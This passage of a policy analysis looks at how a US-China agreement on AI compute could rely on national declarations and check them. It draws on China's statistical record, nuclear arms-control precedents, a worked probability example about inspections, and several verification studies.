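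Chinese critics also doubt American assurances. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong complains that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had assessed the safety of its Mythos model alone or with other institutions. The complaint is about safety tests, but a Chinese official could make the same objection to a list of training runs.

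A state that is trying to be open can also produce figures that don't add up. In 1996 the US government published an account of all the plutonium it had made or acquired for its weapons programme. The records and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for 350 bombs by the IAEA's standard. Decades of poor measurement and paperwork probably caused the difference. If China had reported the same gap, many American officials would have suspected a secret stockpile.

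### Three readings of the Chinese record

Beijing has sometimes withheld or redefined its figures. It suspended the youth unemployment rate at a record high, changed its carbon-intensity measure when it was about to miss a target, and stopped its plutonium reports. These cases give an official some reason to think Beijing is disposed to deceive, but nobody has shown that it published a number it knew to be false in any of them. A government that generally falsified its figures would also be unlikely to publish corrections as embarrassing as the 2015 coal revision. The more specific danger is that Beijing would file accurate declarations while they were harmless, then stop filing them or change the definitions once they became awkward.

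A more generous reading, that China measures badly but improves under scrutiny, is best supported where Beijing itself wanted better numbers. There, coal data became more complete after each census, and reported pollution rose sharply when air monitors went online. CFC-11 is the main example of improvement after exposure from abroad, but production may already have been falling. China stopped reporting its plutonium as the subject became more sensitive. Scrutiny would therefore probably reduce the errors that Beijing also wants to fix, such as inflated figures from mayors. A cap on compute would reverse many of the incentives to report, and Beijing might then be less keen to find its own undeclared chips.

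Others argue that China's record matters little, because no serious agreement would rely on unchecked reports. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI advances, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

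This is right as advice on how to design an agreement. But governments do sign agreements that depend on unchecked reports, as they did with biological weapons and civilian plutonium. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a system that would also depend on such reports. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, and each would presumably decide which of its own incidents to report. Even under a stricter agreement, inspectors would miss some violations, so officials would still need to judge how likely cheating was in the first place.

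### How much a clean inspection changes

Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 10% chance that China is cheating. Out of 100 states in the same position, 10 would be cheating and 90 would be complying. If all 100 declare that they comply, the official learns nothing from the declarations, and the chance that any one of the states is cheating is still 10%.

Now suppose inspectors run a check that catches 60% of cheats and never accuses an honest state. They catch six of the ten cheats, which leaves 94 states with a clean result. Four of those 94 are cheating, so a clean result lowers the chance that a state is cheating from 10% to about 4.3% (4 ÷ 94). The declaration alone had left it at 10%.

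The three readings of China's record matter here because they lead to different starting suspicions.

| Suspicion before the check | After a clean result from a check that catches 60% | Share of cheats a check must catch to bring suspicion down to 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 60% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 96% |

An official who starts at 50% would need a far better check than a colleague who starts at 10%, and that check might be much more intrusive or might not exist. The two could therefore accept all the same inspection results and still disagree about whether to stay in the agreement.

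A second check that also catches 60% of cheats would reduce the suspicion from 4.3% to about 1.7%, but only if it can catch those the first one missed. Wasil and colleagues compare combining imperfect methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. If an inspector compares a chip inventory with an electricity declaration prepared by the same ministry, the second check may miss the same cheats as the first, and the suspicion could stay close to 4.3%.

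False alarms also weaken the evidence. If the check wrongly flags 5% of the 90 honest states, it will flag four or five of them as well as the six cheats. A flagged state would then have only a 57% chance of being a cheat, which would justify a visit or an urgent question but not an accusation.

All of these percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch a state hiding AI compute, and a state that expected to be caught would be less likely to cheat.

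Officials also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who said of the INF Treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) takes a similar lesson from nuclear arms control and advises AI negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking.

Insisting on more certainty can prevent an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the number of on-site inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed tests underground, where an explosion is hardest to tell from an earthquake. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has still not taken effect.

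### What a declaration is still good for

Inspectors need a declaration as a baseline. They cannot draw a random sample of racks without a list of racks, or compare a site's electricity use with its chips if nobody has said which chips are there. According to Harack and colleagues, working out what a cluster is doing from data on its hardware use alone is very difficult, even when the operator is hiding nothing. The task is much easier if the operator has said what to expect.

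A declaration also makes a claim that evidence can contradict. An inspector can test almost nothing in "We comply with the agreement", but could disprove "this building holds 20,000 H100s and drew 28 megawatts in March" in several ways. North Korea's declaration was useful to inspectors because it gave an amount, a date and a number of occasions. The more detail an agreement requires, the harder it is to invent consistent figures, and some cheats might refuse to file. If two of the ten cheats in the earlier example refused, the chance that a state that did file was cheating would fall from 10% to about 8% before any inspection.

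The declaration also has a legal use. Without one, a state could say that a newly discovered data centre was ordinary and had never been secret. If the agreement required the state to declare every large site, omitting one would be a violation regardless of what its chips were used for.

Inspectors can also compare declarations from different years. Suppose a state declares 1.6 million H100-equivalents, then reports that it acquired 500,000 and retired 50,000 over the next year. Its second declaration should be 2.05 million. If it declares 1.9 million, it has to explain the other 150,000. A state could avoid this kind of gap by leaving out the same chips every year, but it would also have to keep them out of its records of purchases, repairs and electricity use.

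Comparisons like this, and the balance of chip-hours described earlier, work only if everyone counts in the same way. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a data centre might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the work would seem to be missing, although the operator had hidden nothing. Panda calls definitions annoying and critical, and the definition of an operation would have to specify whether repeated calculations count.

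A declaration can also mislead inspectors by drawing their attention to the sites it lists, as happened in Iraq. An agreement should therefore set aside money and staff to look for undeclared sites.

### How three studies use self-reports

Baker's nuclear study describes the most traditional arrangement, in which states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about undeclared sites. For AI, Baker suggests starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker also argues that governments could overcome the objection that declarations reveal data centre locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

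Harack and colleagues are less sure that militaries would accept this if they came to depend on AI chips. They also begin with declarations, and they expect satellites and spies to discourage states from leaving out large sites. But they want the computers to produce evidence too, because outsiders cannot see what a chip is calculating. During training, the computers would send inspectors a cryptographic commitment to the exact data and program in use, similar to the hashes described earlier. A data centre that both sides trusted could later check the real files against the commitment.

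The operator would still make the report but could not secretly change it afterwards. Harack and colleagues think such a system could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The system would cover only computers inside the scheme.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, starts from the claims a government or company would make. It examines how to turn a broad goal into a "checkable claim", then discusses verifying that claim through oversight, proof or infrastructure. A visit by inspectors would presumably count as oversight, and a cryptographic commitment as proof. According to the paper, the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as talks with governments and companies.

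The Safe AI Forum paper is also evidence that some Chinese researchers are willing to discuss verifying declarations rather than asking others to take them on trust. These researchers do not speak for Beijing, which has not accepted any system for verifying declarations.

All three studies treat a self-report as something to test, but they differ mainly in who or what produces the evidence. Baker relies heavily on inspectors to establish that the chips and their built-in checks are genuine, Harack and colleagues add records made by the computers, and Shih and colleagues allow several combinations. Baker and colleagues would keep the declarations confidential, and they note that a list of who owns chips is less sensitive than an account of how the owners use them. A chip inventory may therefore be the easiest declaration to negotiate.

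It may also be the quickest to start checking. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to verify where chips are, who is using them and for what. They think regulators could introduce all of these methods in about a year. They designed the methods for American export controls, but suggest that the same methods could also help monitor an international agreement. The table lists the main weaknesses of each kind of declaration and the best available ways to check it.

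| Declaration | Likeliest error | Best outside check | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Owners leave out smuggled chips, or firms outside the technology sector go uncounted | Compare the total with suppliers' sales and factory records, then count random racks | A secret site with smuggled chips or Chinese-made chips missing from factory records |
| Electricity use | The operator counts computing power as cooling, or leaves out power generated on site | Compare the site's meters with the substation's, and inspect any generators | What the chips are computing, and any chips that are switched off |
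| Training runs | The developer understates the chip-hours, or declares one long run as several short ones | Repeat random stretches of training from saved copies, and account for all the cluster's hours | Runs on undeclared chips, and spare time hidden by claiming that the chips ran slowly |
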